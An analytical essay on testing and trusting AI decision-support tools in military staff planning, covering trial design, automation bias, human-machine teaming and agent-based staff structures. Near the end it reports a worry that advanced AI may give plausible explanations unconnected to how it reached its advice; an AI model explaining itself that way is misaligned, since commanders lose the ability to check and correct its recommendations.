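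*Offline Multimodal Large Language Models for Decision Support in Air Operations* (Dantas, Cunha and Dietzsch, 2026) describes a Brazilian Air Force pilot study in which four image analysts took a ten-question test on the manual they use to identify radars and antennas. With the manual to hand, the analysts scored 8 out of 10 and took 26.5 minutes on average. A language-model system running on one workstation without an internet connection also scored 8, in 7.1 minutes. The analysts then wrote a target report without the system and rated the effort, so that a later trial can test whether the system makes the job easier.

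The researchers call these results descriptive and claim no operational benefit. They are right to be cautious, because 8 correct answers out of 10 is compatible with a true success rate from about 50% to 94%. The analysts are also not planners, but a planning staff could measure its own work the same way before adopting a tool.

### What a sound test needs

Comparing two teams can prove very little. Suppose four staffs would score 58, 66, 71 and 79 out of 100 on the same problem because some staffs are better than others. If one of them is given a tool that has no effect and is compared with one of the others, the staff with the tool wins in six of the 12 possible comparisons. The average gap between two of these staffs is about 11 points, which would look like a clear result in a report.

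Each staff of 16 officers produces one plan, so the 32 students at Fort Leavenworth provided at most two cases for comparing plans.

A test could have ten pairs of staffs compete, with one staff in each pair chosen at random to use the tool. If the tool had no effect and there were no ties, the staffs using it would win nine or more of the ten contests only about 1% of the time (11 chances in 1,024), so a result like that would be hard to attribute to luck.

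Assigning officers to groups by lot also prevents the keenest from all ending up with the tool, provided that the tool's builders don't take part in the trial. Both groups need the same briefing pack, prepared equally well, and the same amount of training. Planning time should be measured until the plan is ready to issue, so that it includes the time spent correcting the tool's output.

The graders must not know which plan came from which staff. They may recognise machine-written plans by their length and phrasing, so someone else would first have to put every plan into the same template. At least two graders should score each plan separately, against criteria the organisers set beforehand. If the graders disagree widely, their scores cannot support a conclusion about the tool.

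Tests need more than one scenario, because a tool may happen to suit a particular one, or a company may have prepared its data for it unusually well. Each staff could plan for two different problems, one with the tool and one without, and half the staffs could use the tool first. This would also control for a practice effect like the one in DASH 1.

The opponent should be a team of officers who are free to change their moves when they see a weakness. A plan that beats a passive enemy, like the one in COA-GPT's test, may fail against one that reacts. Independent umpires, rather than the tool being tested, should judge the results, without knowing which side had help. At Fort Leavenworth, the agent judged the results of its own side's plan.

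The staff's understanding is easy to test. Halfway through the game, the organisers could switch off the tool, announce that the main port has closed, and time how long the staff takes to produce a workable change to the plan. They would announce the same closure to the unaided staffs and time them too. The War College team that was slow to drop Donovan's plan in July 2025 might have done badly on such a test.

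A staff college could run this comparison. Fort Leavenworth already had some teams using the agent and others working by hand, so it mainly needed random assignment, blind graders and more teams. But Williams and Joyce want AI-enabled war games to become the default in every planning exercise at the college, starting in the 2026–27 academic year. If the Army follows that advice before running the comparison, the college will have no unaided teams left to compare.

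## When do planners trust the machine too much or too little?

Planners are most likely to trust a model too much when the task is hard, time is short and they doubt their own ability. They are most likely to trust it too little when they are sure of themselves or believe nobody has tested the tool properly. The evidence comes mainly from surveys and from experiments on tasks simpler than planning. The published results of the 2025 and 2026 war games and sprints do not show how often officers accepted bad advice or rejected good advice.

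Over-reliance means accepting a tool's output when it is wrong. The tendency to do this is called automation bias, which also includes missing a problem because the tool gave no warning. Under-reliance means rejecting output that is right, a tendency researchers call algorithm aversion. An officer with calibrated trust follows the tool when it is right and overrules it when it is wrong.

### Two error rates

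Suppose a model gives a staff officer 100 recommendations, 80 right and 20 wrong. Over-reliance is the share of the wrong ones that the officer accepts, and under-reliance is the share of the right ones that the officer rejects.

| Officer | Wrong advice accepted | Right advice rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 20 of 20 (100%) | 0 of 80 (0%) |
| Accepts 80 at random | 16 of 20 (80%) | 16 of 80 (20%) |
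| Checks, then accepts 80 | 4 of 20 (20%) | 4 of 80 (5%) |

Two of these officers each accept 80 recommendations from a tool that is right 80% of the time, but only the one who checks them can tell good advice from bad. Counting acceptances would not show this difference, and neither would surveys of how much officers trust AI.

Measuring either rate requires knowing the correct answers. A movement time is either right or wrong, but experts can disagree about a course of action long after the exercise is over. Aircraft recognition is much easier to study because each answer can be checked.

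### Friend or enemy?

In a 2022 survey for *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023; journal version 2024), Horowitz and Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries whether aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. Participants had seven or ten seconds to judge each aircraft by its wings and tail. They then received advice, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was right.

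People with the least background in AI had a 20% chance of changing their answer after advice from the algorithm. The chance was 25% for people with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. It was about 3.5 percentage points higher in the harder rounds, and about one point lower for each extra correct answer in the five practice rounds.

Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge of AI makes people overconfident in it. But their figures count every change of answer, including changes from wrong to right, so the 16% figure could reflect good judgment or just reluctance to change. It is also an estimate for a level of knowledge that few participants had, since only 25 answered both quiz questions about AI correctly.

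In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the academy that trains many of the U.S. Army's future officers, did the same task. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were also young and had attended university. The comparison used only the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough to work out the answer themselves.

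| AI advice in the easier rounds | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Trials counted | 516 | 1,592 |
| Followed wrong advice, as a share of all trials | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Rejected right advice, as a share of all trials | 44.4% | 45.1% |
| Estimated chance of following advice that was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The last row is the best measure of over-reliance because it excludes trials where the advice was right. By that measure, the cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public.

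Kahn and colleagues think military education and lessons about AI may explain the gap, but they do not claim to have proved it. The cadets did the task three years after the public, when AI was far more familiar, and fewer than half of the cadets contacted took part. The cadets were also better at recognising aircraft, getting 77% of their practice answers right, compared with 52% for the public. The public did hardly better than guessing, so they had good reason to take advice. But the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores.

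The 44% figure for rejected advice is probably too high. Kahn and colleagues say they kept only the trials in which the AI contradicted a participant's first answer. But 236 cadets each did five easy rounds, and four ninths of those rounds included AI advice, which would give about 524 trials before any exclusions. The researchers counted 516, so they seem to have kept nearly all of them, including those in which a cadet was already right and the AI agreed. A cadet who then kept that answer would be counted as rejecting right advice. The researchers also warn that people may keep an answer because they are confident in it, not because they distrust the machine.

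The experiment also differs from staff work in that every cadet had an answer before seeing the machine's. A staff that asks a model for the first draft has no answer of its own to defend, so it may accept bad advice more often than the cadets did.

### Why a staff keeps a bad draft

A division operations officer told Barry and Wilcox, for their Modern War Institute article, that short-handed or inexperienced staffs often find it easier "to edit than create". Editing focuses on what is already in the draft, so if a model's plan sends the whole brigade down the highway to the river, the staff may correct the convoy times and add a fuel stop without considering the hill road. This is anchoring, in which the first proposal influences all later thinking, as happened in the War College's game of 18 July 2025.

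Smooth writing makes a draft harder to doubt. *The Metacognitive Demands and Opportunities of Generative AI* (2023) reviews psychological research in which information that was easy to process made people more confident in it, and they then put less effort into further thought. A model usually writes guesses as fluently as facts, whereas a captain's rough draft often shows where he was unsure through an unfinished sentence or a question mark beside a number.

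A record of success has a similar effect. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate tools than with tools of varying accuracy. A short record is also weak evidence of reliability. A tool that is right 95% of the time has a 36% chance of answering 20 questions in a row correctly, so a week without a mistake doesn't rule out many later ones. The record may also come from a different task, and twenty correct answers about doctrine are little evidence that the tool will get a travel time right.

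In *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) studied how people check AI output at work. They surveyed 319 people who used generative AI in their jobs at least once a week and collected 936 examples of tasks. Respondents said they had thought critically in 555 of them, or 59%. They were less likely to say so when they were confident that AI could do the task, and more likely when they were confident that they could do it themselves or judge the result.

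*When Does GenAI Use Support Critical Thinking?* (Akgun and Toker, 2026) reports that general trust in AI was not a significant predictor in this survey. An officer may therefore be sceptical of AI in general and still accept a fuel estimate without checking it because the model seems good at such estimates.

Self-reports like these can show what people noticed about their own work and what they thought hindered it. Some of Lee and colleagues' respondents blamed time pressure. But the survey did not test whether the AI's output was correct, or whether people who reported less critical thinking made more mistakes. Some may have had good reason to be confident in the tool, in which case checking less was calibrated trust. The survey also cannot separate cause from effect. *Understanding, Protecting, and Augmenting Human Cognition with Generative AI* (2025), a summary of a research workshop,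 calls causal tests an important direction for ongoing research.

Microsoft Research, which employed most of the survey team, adds that people may review output less critically when a task seems unimportant. This is risky in staff work because larger tasks depend on smaller ones. For example, the spacing between vehicles may look like a clerical detail, but an error in it can cause two columns to reach a bridge at the same time.

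A staff can also lose track of who is responsible for checking the model's output. The captain who prompts the model may assume that the operations officer will check the times, while the operations officer assumes that the captain already has. Sometimes the organisation encourages reliance on automation. Horowitz and Kahn describe two accidents in 2003 in which failures in the Patriot missile system's automated tracking and identification contributed to three deaths. The standard practice of defaulting to the automated settings made the accidents more likely.

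Writers disagree about a more recent case, Lavender, a system Israel used in Gaza to help identify targets. Barry and Wilcox present its human overseers as having handed their decisions to the machine. Kahn and colleagues think early reports that operators had only seconds to decide were probably wrong, and that the system's use reflected the level of confidence commanders had accepted. If Kahn and colleagues are right, teaching operators to be sceptical would not have solved the problem, because commanders set the standard.

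### Sound advice that officers ignore

Trusting a machine too little can also kill people. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that output and trusted their own mistaken judgment.

In planning, ignored advice is harder to notice. When the agent at Fort Leavenworth reported a fuel shortage that the supply officers had missed, the officers could have dismissed the report as another of the agent's errors. The plan might then have failed weeks later without anyone connecting the failure to the warning. Kahn and colleagues also cite research showing that people blame harmful inaction less than harmful action, even when the results are equally bad. This gives an officer a reason to ignore the machine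 as the safer choice.

Self-confidence may help an experienced planner catch a bad AI draft, but it may also make him dismiss a good one. Lee and colleagues found that self-confident workers reported more critical thinking. Horowitz and Kahn cite earlier experiments by Chong and colleagues in which low self-confidence made people more willing to rely on AI, while high self-confidence could lead them to reject its advice unfairly.

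In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) tested what makes senior officers willing to trust AI. In October 2023, officers at the Army and Naval War Colleges each rated nine descriptions of a military AI system in an imaginary war. The descriptions varied at random in nine features, such as the system's purpose, its precision and the amount of human control. Average trust, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.70 for the most precise systems and 0.59 for those with moderate precision. The officers also trusted AI more for collecting intelligence than for strikes, and more when humans kept some control.

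These preferences are sensible, and they suggest that officers do not defer to just any machine. But the officers rated descriptions of systems and received no advice to follow or reject. The descriptions also stated how precise each system was, which a planner seldom knows about a language model. Lushenko warns that users can be so sceptical that they intervene constantly and lose the benefit of the tool. Earlier, Lushenko (2024) reported in *Trust but verify* that service members generally questioned the merits of working with AI in a war against a near-equal enemy.

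Planners often have good reason to distrust an unexplained answer. Suppose a model recommends the hill road without giving a reason, and the operations officer has ten minutes before he briefs the commander. He cannot tell whether the model has found a real advantage or misread the map, so he rejects the recommendation. If the hill road later proves better, his refusal will be counted as under-reliance in the table of error rates, even though it was reasonable given what he knew.

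Checking everything is a form of under-reliance too, because it treats reliable and unreliable output alike. If an annex contains 60 figures and an officer needs three minutes to check each one, checking them all takes three of the brigade's 24 hours. Checking only the 12 figures that could change the plan takes 36 minutes. But if one figure in 20 is wrong, the 48 unchecked figures will contain two or three errors on average, so the staff has to decide which errors it can accept.

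### Losing the skill to check

Officers who leave routine work to a machine can lose the practice they need to catch its mistakes. Lee and colleagues trace this argument to Bainbridge, who called it an irony of automation. When machines do the routine work and people handle only the exceptions, people no longer get the practice that would prepare them for those exceptions. A captain who has never built a movement table may not notice that the model has given the first vehicle's arrival time as the whole column's.

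Some evidence suggests that people make less effort when they use these tools. Lee and colleagues' respondents mostly reported that critical thinking took less effort with AI. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) cites a study that recorded brain activity during essay writing and suggested an immediate drop in mental effort with AI assistance. Microsoft Research says users may also retain less of what they read and write.

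However, a drop in effort does not prove that planners will lose skill over time. Lee and colleagues call the evidence for "digital amnesia", the idea that relying on technology damages memory, largely inconclusive. To find out whether officers lose their planning skills, an army would have to test them without the tool, give half of them the tool for a year, and then test everyone again without it.

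Some of the lost skills, such as formatting an annex by hand, may not matter. But a staff needs to keep the skills it uses to judge the tool's output and those it will need when the network fails. It could keep both by planning one in every few exercises without the tool, although those exercises would take longer.

### Remedies and their price

Thinking before asking the model has the best experimental support. Lee and colleagues describe experiments by Buçinca and colleagues on "cognitive forcing functions", features that make users think, such as a wait before the AI's answer appears. These features reduced over-reliance significantly more than simple explanations of the answer did. The experiments did not involve military staffs. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) extends the idea to writing tasks in which users work with an AI's plan.

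The War College's organisers only discouraged early use in July 2025. A firmer rule would have the staff write down its own approach and its main limits, such as ships and fuel, before anyone opens the tool. The staff could then check the model's plan against that list. This might take half an hour, which is feasible for a brigade with 24 hours but not for a crew in the middle of a fight. People may also skip the step if it is optional. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* cites a study whose participants preferred the more automated help because it was easier. A staff that thinks first can also become attached to its own bad idea, so the rule may increase under-reliance.

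An officer can check an AI tool's answer against the sources it shows, but only if he opens them. In Lee and colleagues' survey, 114 of the 319 respondents described comparing AI output with outside sources, but only 23 described checking the references that the AI supplied. Even a genuine reference may not support the claim beside it. Kahn and colleagues warn that explanations can also increase misplaced trust when they are simplistic or mentally demanding, especially among people who know little about AI.

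*Designing AI Integration* (Noll and McConnell, 2026) describes a student group at the Command and General Staff College that tried several remedies together. The group had no intelligence officer, so it used Anthropic's Claude to help judge which of five plans the enemy was following. The students instructed the model to cite the documents it had received and to stop and ask when information was missing or contradictory. They challenged its assessments as 40 reports arrived. They gave more weight than the model did to enemy bridging equipment on one route, but let it maintain its assessment as a contrary view.

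This is a good example of officers using a model without deferring to it. Noll, a student in the group, and McConnell, a professor at the college, say the arguments deepened the students' understanding. But they had no comparison group, and they do not say which plan the enemy was following, so a reader cannot tell whether the students were right to disagree.

The model's final report also gave one enemy plan a probability of 60 to 65% and another 30 to 35%. Such figures help only if they match results, meaning that about 60 of every 100 judgments made with 60% confidence turn out to be right. One exercise cannot show that, and a staff that has never compared the model's past estimates with results should give the percentages no more weight than the rest of the report's text.

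In the West Point experiment, cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as having "undergone extensive testing and training" as when it was said to be still in testing. Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign of good calibration, but the experiment set the accuracy of the advice at random, so the adviser presented as tested was no more accurate. The cadets responded sensibly to a claim they could not check, and a vendor's exaggerated claim would have swayed them just as much.

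A staff could instead assign someone to attack the machine's plan. Lee and colleagues cite studies in which conflict-filled discussion encouraged critical thinking, and in which people reasoned better when AI explanations were phrased as questions. Neither finding shows that a designated critic improves a military plan. The job also takes an officer away from other work, which is hard on a small plans cell. The critic should probably not have worked on the draft and needs the authority to delay it, or the review becomes a formality that everyone expects the plan to pass.

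Lyell and Coiera's review indirectly supports making models fail in training, since people made fewer automation-bias errors with tools whose accuracy varied. Instructors could plant a wrong bridge limit in a model's output and see who finds it. But too many failures could teach officers to trust the model too little. Horowitz and Kahn cite research in which people distrusted a system after seeing it fail, even if it was normally very reliable. A useful exercise would mix sound and bad advice, then score officers on how often they accept the bad and reject the sound. This takes training time but adds no work during the operation.

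Wilcox and Metcalf also want staffs to stop using AI as soon as it begins to erode their understanding of the plan, and to work without it until they understand the plan again. They argue that a person will have to brief the plan and bear the consequences. They report no test of this rule. Its weakness is that a staff may not notice what it has failed to understand, especially if the plan reads well.

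The executive officer could surprise the planners with a closed port or a broken bridge, as in a trial of the tool, rather than wait for someone to feel confused. If they cannot change the plan without the tool, the staff goes back to the map. Doing this in the sixth hour of 24 might set the staff back an hour or two. By the twentieth hour, they may have no time to start again, and the commander will have to either issue the order late or use a plan that his own officers cannot explain.

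## How should the work be divided between staff and machine?

A staff gains from a model's plans only if it can tell the good ones from the bad. Officers improve on the machine if they replace many flawed plans and few sound ones, but if they misjudge too often, they would do better to accept every plan. The right division of work therefore differs from task to task and changes as the software improves. Some writers propose much smaller staffs built around AI agents, but the main study behind that proposal did not compare such a staff with an ordinary one.

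### From chess to the centaur

Much of the military writing on human-machine teams borrows from chess. Garry Kasparov, the world champion, lost a match to IBM's computer Deep Blue in 1997, and the next year he tried playing with a computer as his partner. *The Chess Master and the Computer* (Kasparov, 2010) describes the match in León, Spain, in which he and the Bulgarian grandmaster Veselin Topalov each used a PC running chess software. The software warned them of tactical blunders, so they could spend more thought on strategy. A month earlier, Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 in ordinary rapid chess. With computers, they drew 3–3, because the machines cancelled out Kasparov's advantage in calculation. A staff that is better at calculating than its enemy could lose that advantage once both have similar tools.

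In 2005 the website Playchess.com held a tournament open to any mix of people and computers. Strong players with ordinary laptops beat Hydra, a supercomputer built for chess. But two American amateurs with three computers won the tournament, ahead of grandmasters who had their own machines. Kasparov concluded that a weak player with a machine and a better process can beat a strong computer and, more remarkably, a strong player with a machine and a worse process.

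This idea is attractive for armies because they can teach ordinary officers a procedure but cannot produce grandmasters on demand. The evidence comes from one tournament. Kasparov credits the amateurs with skill at "coaching" their computers to look deeply into positions, but he does not describe what they did, so a staff could not copy it from his account. He infers largely from their win that their process was better.

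Chess engines then became so strong that the human partner had little left to add. According to Collins, in *Garry Kasparov's Deep Thinking*, Kasparov later wrote that machines will be better than humans at chess for the rest of history. In correspondence chess, players have days for each move and may use engines, so the games are played by teams of human and engine. Strong tournaments now regularly end without a single win. Edwards (2023), who won the 32nd world championship, describes the change in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*. An early champion, Hans Berliner, finished with 12 more wins than losses. Edwards needed only two more wins than losses, and one of his wins came from a clerical error.

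Edwards also shows what a human partner could still contribute shortly before this change. In one game, the engines of the time favoured castling on move 21, which kept an extra pawn but led to an endgame the opponent could hold. Edwards moved a rook instead and reached a winning endgame that was too far ahead for the engines to evaluate. In the world final, he tried to lure an opponent's pawn forward in several stages. One stage took 37 moves, and he believed the next would take more than 50 without a capture or a pawn move, which is a draw under the rules. He therefore changed his plan, and the game was drawn.

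People may still contribute despite the lack of wins. Both sides in these tournaments have an engine, and two nearly perfect defenders will draw even if one of them also has a good idea. Measuring the human contribution would require matches between teams of people and engines and the same engines working alone. In the forum discussion *Do humans still provide value in correspondence chess*, a former highly ranked player said people could still help by comparing several engines and looking for mistakes in published openings.

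People also contribute less when they have little time. Barry, Metcalf and Wilcox, in an article for the Modern War Institute, quote the view that a chess player with 30 to 60 seconds per move "does not add any value" to the computer. A brigade staff with 24 hours to plan is closer to correspondence chess, while a crew in an air battle is closer to the 30-second game. An officer may also know things that nobody has told the model, such as that a bridge is weak or an ally is wavering, whereas a chess engine always has the full position.

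### Centaurs, minotaurs and the drift between them

Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, applied the chess idea to war. Barry, Metcalf and Wilcox quote him arguing that the best systems will combine human and machine intelligence and use the advantages of each. The human directs and the machine supplies speed and strength, an arrangement Scharre called centaur warfighting, after the creature with a human head and torso on a horse's body.

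In a "minotaur" team, named after the monster with a bull's head and a human body, the machine directs the humans. Barry and his colleagues give the example of an Amazon warehouse, where software decides which goods must go to which address and workers fetch them. They also quote the philosophers Robert Sparrow and Adam Henschke, who write that people in such a team become "the hands of the machine". One reason to expect military minotaurs is that software has advanced faster at mental work than robots have at moving over rough ground, so even if a program chooses which hill to cross, infantry still have to cross it on foot.

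In a later article for the Modern War Institute, Barry and Wilcox worked out a version for each level of war, which they call the neocentaur.

| Level | Division of work | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic (national and theater strategy) | People decide, with advice from hybrid systems | Leaders hand moral and political choices to a machine |
| Operational (here, corps and division headquarters) | Intelligence and fires sections use generative tools designed to give repeatable answers. Logistics and planning sections use hybrid systems and avoid purely generative tools for courses of action | Overloaded staffs stop exercising their own judgment |
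| Tactical (small units) | AI helps leaders understand and coordinate the fight, while people do most of the movement on the ground | Small actions have strategic effects that headquarters must grasp quickly |

Barry and Wilcox fear "minotaur drift", in which a staff starts out directing the machine and gradually comes to be directed by it, without anyone deciding that this should happen. For example, a division's planners are short of time, so they edit the model's draft and skip some of the checks. The draft works well enough, so they check less the next day. After a week, the officers are mainly carrying out the software's proposals. Barry and Wilcox see the greatest risk in division headquarters during a crisis and in corps headquarters during large-scale combat. They want leaders to avoid the drift at the strategic level and to permit it at lower levels only by a deliberate order.

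Their scheme has a weak point in the fires section, which chooses and attacks targets. Their main example of drift is Lavender, the Israeli targeting system, yet they would give the fires and intelligence sections generative tools for target analysis. They would limit those tools to "deterministic" versions, but staff can still lose the habit of checking a machine that gives the same answer every time. They acknowledge that this level needs more experiments.

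The level of war is also a crude guide, because a single brigade headquarters may face very different kinds of decisions on the same morning. Few people would object to a minotaur arrangement, in which the machine directs the human, for scheduling convoys. If a tested route planner sets a convoy's departure for 06:40, the captain should send it then unless he knows of something missing from the program's data. But he should not let a language model decide that the convoy matters more than the refugees on the road.

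### When a team beats both its members

Suppose a machine writes 100 plans and 80 are sound, while 60% of the staff's own plans are sound. Officers review each machine plan and may replace it with one of their own.

In the first case, the staff replace half of the 20 flawed plans and a tenth of the 80 sound ones. They keep 72 sound plans and write 18 new ones, of which 60%, or 10.8, are sound. The total is 82.8 sound plans, more than either the machine or the staff would produce alone.

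In the second case, they catch only a fifth of the flawed plans. They again keep 72 sound plans but write only 12 new ones, which add 7.2 sound plans. The total is 79.2, so the review takes up the staff's time and makes the result slightly worse.

| What the staff does | Flawed plans replaced | Sound plans replaced | Sound plans at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 0 of 20 | 0 of 80 | 80 |
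| Reviews well | 10 of 20 | 8 of 80 | 82.8 |
| Reviews badly | 4 of 20 | 8 of 80 | 79.2 |
| Writes every plan itself | 20 of 20 | 80 of 80 | 60 |

More generally, let *p* be the share of the machine's plans that are sound and *q* the share of the staff's. Let *c* be the share of flawed plans that the staff replaces and *r* the share of sound ones. The team beats the machine when

*q* × *c* × (1 − *p*) > (1 − *q*) × *r* × *p*

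The left side represents flawed plans that the staff turns into sound ones, and the right side represents sound plans that the staff spoils. With the numbers above, the staff has to replace flawed plans at more than 2⅔ times the rate at which it replaces sound ones. If it replaces 10% of the sound plans, it must replace about 27% of the flawed ones to break even.

Now suppose the machine improves until 95 of its 100 plans are sound, while the staff stays the same. Even if the officers catch all five flawed plans, replacing a tenth of the sound ones leaves 94.2 sound plans, fewer than the 95 they would have had by accepting everything. Something similar probably happened in chess. As the engines made fewer mistakes, a player who overruled them had to be right far more often for the team to benefit.

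A better staff changes the result just as much. If the staff's own plans are sound 80% of the time, like the original machine's, it increases the number of sound plans whenever it replaces a larger share of the machine's flawed plans than of its sound ones. This is a practical reason to keep officers good at planning without the tool, since a staff that has lost the skill cannot write a good replacement even when it spots a flaw.

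Two simplifications in the example make the staff look better. It assumes that the staff's replacement plans are as good on the problems where the machine failed as on any others, although those problems may be hard for everyone. It also ignores the hours needed to write 18 new plans. In practice, an officer would often repair a flawed plan instead of replacing it, which is quicker but may leave other faults in place.

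Experiments in other fields show a similar pattern. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis of 106 experiments from 2020 to mid-2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two working alone. Teams outperformed the better of the two when the people were stronger than the AI, and fell short when the AI was stronger. They also fell short on tasks that required a decision, and did better when they had to create something, such as a text. These averages count against the common assumption that adding a human to a good system improves it, but most of the experiments tested older kinds of AI, so the results do not predict how a staff would do with a 2026 model.

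To show whether people and a tool work better together than either does alone, a trial must score the people, the tool and the combination. The Air Force's first sprint in 2025 compared crews with and without tools but did not score the tools alone. The third sprint compared people against tools, but the Air Force published no score for the two working together. In that sprint, 97% of the best tool's plans were viable, compared with 48% of the operators' plans. If those rates held generally, operators who caught every flawed plan from the tool would still have to replace fewer than three in a hundred of its sound plans with their own to improve on its results. The comparison favoured the tool in several ways, so the real limit is probably less strict. Even so, the published result gives no reason to assume that the operators would have helped.

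Pfaff (2026), who directs research at the Army War College, raises a deeper problem with any such count in *From Reliability to Fit*. He borrows a distinction between puzzles, which have a right answer, such as whether a vehicle is an enemy tank, and mysteries, which do not, such as what the enemy commander intends to do next. A plan can fail even if it was the best one available, or succeed despite bad reasoning. Pfaff would therefore ask how well the whole system of people, software and procedures fits its surroundings, rather than how reliable the model is. He would look at whether the system notices what matters, produces plausible explanations and revises them when events change. He expects machines to take over most work on enemy positions and relative strength, leaving soldiers to form and test ideas about the enemy's intent and their own options.

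Pfaff is right that nobody can mark every plan as sound or flawed, but a staff can find many flaws without knowing what the enemy intends. For example, a plan may need more fuel than the port can supply. A staff can count how often it catches such flaws. Pfaff's idea of fit is harder to use because he gives no scale for it and no example of a staff that measured it. Without a scale, a staff that likes its tool could declare the fit good.

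He also reports an argument by the philosopher John Zerilli and colleagues that AI can be most dangerous when it is most reliable, because people stop watching it. In the invented example, the machine with 95 sound plans leaves five flawed ones if nobody checks them, while the weaker machine leaves about 17 even with the good reviewers. The reliable machine would be more dangerous only if its few mistakes were much worse than the weaker machine's. That is possible in war, where one unnoticed error can lose a brigade, but someone would have to show it for the particular tool.

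### Three designs for a smaller staff

Agents raise the same questions on a larger scale, since they can carry out a whole series of staff tasks before a person sees the result. The best-known proposal is in *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations* (Jensen and Strohmeyer, 2025), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. The Pentagon's digital and AI office paid for the report. Jensen had earlier helped create Hermes for the Marines, and Strohmeyer directs agentic warfare at Scale AI, which sells the kind of software the report recommends.

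They argue that the modern staff, with separate sections for functions such as intelligence, operations and logistics, still follows a pattern from Napoleon's time. Armies have added people to handle more information, and those people now spend much of their time coordinating with one another. Jensen calls the result a "coordination nightmare" in Defense One's *AI is about to reshape command structures that haven't changed much* (2025). A large headquarters is also easy to find. An image in the article shows a brigade's electronic emissions at Fort Irwin, with the command posts in bright red.

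Jensen and Strohmeyer propose three replacements, each based loosely on the work of a different sociologist.

| Design | What the agents do | What the people do | Weak point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Networked | One agent per function, such as intelligence or logistics, passes results to the others | Small teams work with their section's agent and review its output | An attack that breaks the links between agents |
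| Relational | Several clusters of agents each produce a complete plan | A "switcher", probably the commander, compares the plans and chooses | A commander who lacks the experience to ask the right questions |
| Adaptive | A planning agent develops options, and operations agents adjust them to supplies, readiness and the enemy | A small staff guides the planning agent, and the commander decides | Constant revision that delays decisions or overwhelms the staff |

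For the brigade at the river, in a networked staff, an intelligence team and its agent would predict the enemy's approach, and the fires agent would use that prediction to plan the artillery fire. In a relational staff, one cluster of agents might plan a defence of the river while another planned an attack across it, and the commander would compare the two plans. An adaptive staff would keep revising a single defensive plan as fuel ran down or the enemy changed direction.

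To compare the designs, Jensen and Strohmeyer loaded more than 200 texts into Scale AI's Donovan, including Chinese military doctrine and works by the three sociologists. They had ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude explain each sociologist's ideas, then imagine a staff based on them, list its strengths and weaknesses, and assess how it would cope with three Chinese campaigns. Experienced officers discussed the models' answers in three workshops, averaging about ten officers each. The models also scored each design 90 times.

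| Average score | Networked | Relational | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blockade | 3.37 | 3.60 | 4.07 |
| Missile and air strikes | 4.10 | 3.50 | 4.40 |
| Landing | 3.30 | 4.60 | 4.23 |
| Overall, as published | 3.59 | 3.90 | 4.39 |
| Overall, recalculated from the three scenarios | 3.59 | 3.90 | 4.23 |

According to the report's summary, the adaptive staff scored highest in every scenario, but the relational staff scored highest in the landing scenario. The adaptive staff's published overall average also does not match its three scenario averages, although the other two designs' averages do, so at least one of the adaptive staff's figures must be wrong. If its overall average is recalculated from the scenario averages, the adaptive staff still leads, by a third of a point instead of half a point.

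The bigger problem is that the scores measure only how well language models thought three imaginary organisations would fight, based on descriptions the models had written themselves. No staff planned anything, and no simulation tested a plan. Jensen and Strohmeyer report that the differences are statistically significant, so they are unlikely to come from random variation between runs. But repeated runs show only that the models' judgements are consistent. If all three models give higher scores to anything with the word "adaptive" in its name, the 90 scores will consistently reflect that bias.

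Judgments by models can be useful when researchers check them against human experts, as the WARBENCH team did. Jensen and Strohmeyer's officers discussed the results but did not produce their own scores. The models' scores also showed statistically significant differences on two of the three designs, which weakens the claim of consensus. An easy improvement would be to repeat the test with neutral names, the descriptions in random order, and the ordinary staff as a fourth design.

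The most important limitation is that the report scored no traditional staff, even though it claims that smaller staffs "consistently generated more viable options faster" than larger traditional ones. The scores therefore cannot support a decision to cut any headquarters. They are more useful as a list of weak points to test, such as the commander becoming a bottleneck in a relational staff.

Jensen and Strohmeyer call their results "only illustrative", and their first recommendation is a multi-year programme of war games that tests competing staff designs against the same threats. They also concede that agents could destroy the value officers get from planning itself, and that human discretion may be safer at the start of a blockade, when a small clash could lead to a wider war. Jensen's article in The Conversation, *AI is about to radically alter military command structures* (2025), calls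 for testing how well staffs that use agents withstand cyber and electronic attack, and for teaching officers to build agents.

Harrell's account of American divisions, where large staffs still have very small plans cells, partly supports this complaint. That could be a reason to use agents, or to move people into those cells from other sections, which would be easier to try. Jensen and Strohmeyer want officers to take over when the network fails, but a headquarters that has cut its staff because it uses agents may have too few officers left to do the agents' work. Even Scale AI describes AI as "unreliable without humans".

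### Should a commander follow advice nobody can explain?

Hill and Blair (2025) look further ahead in *Alien Oracles*, to machines that plan better than people do. Hill teaches at the Army War College, and Blair is an officer at Army Cyber Command. They begin with General Ulysses S. Grant's 1863 campaign against Vicksburg, when he left his supply lines and marched deep into enemy territory. His subordinate William Tecumseh Sherman expected disaster but obeyed, and Vicksburg fell.

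Hill and Blair argue that advanced AI will find strategies that people miss, as the program AlphaGo did in the game of Go with a move that experts at first took for a mistake. The more original a strategy is, they say, the harder it will be for a commander to understand. The machine may also offer an explanation that sounds reasonable but has little to do with how it reached its answer, and nobody will have time to check. They conclude that a commander will have to choose between following advice he doesn't understand and losing to an enemy who follows such advice. They add that scepticism has a drawback, citing a 2024 study of a simulated Taiwan crisis in which leaders slowed down to question an AI's recommendations.

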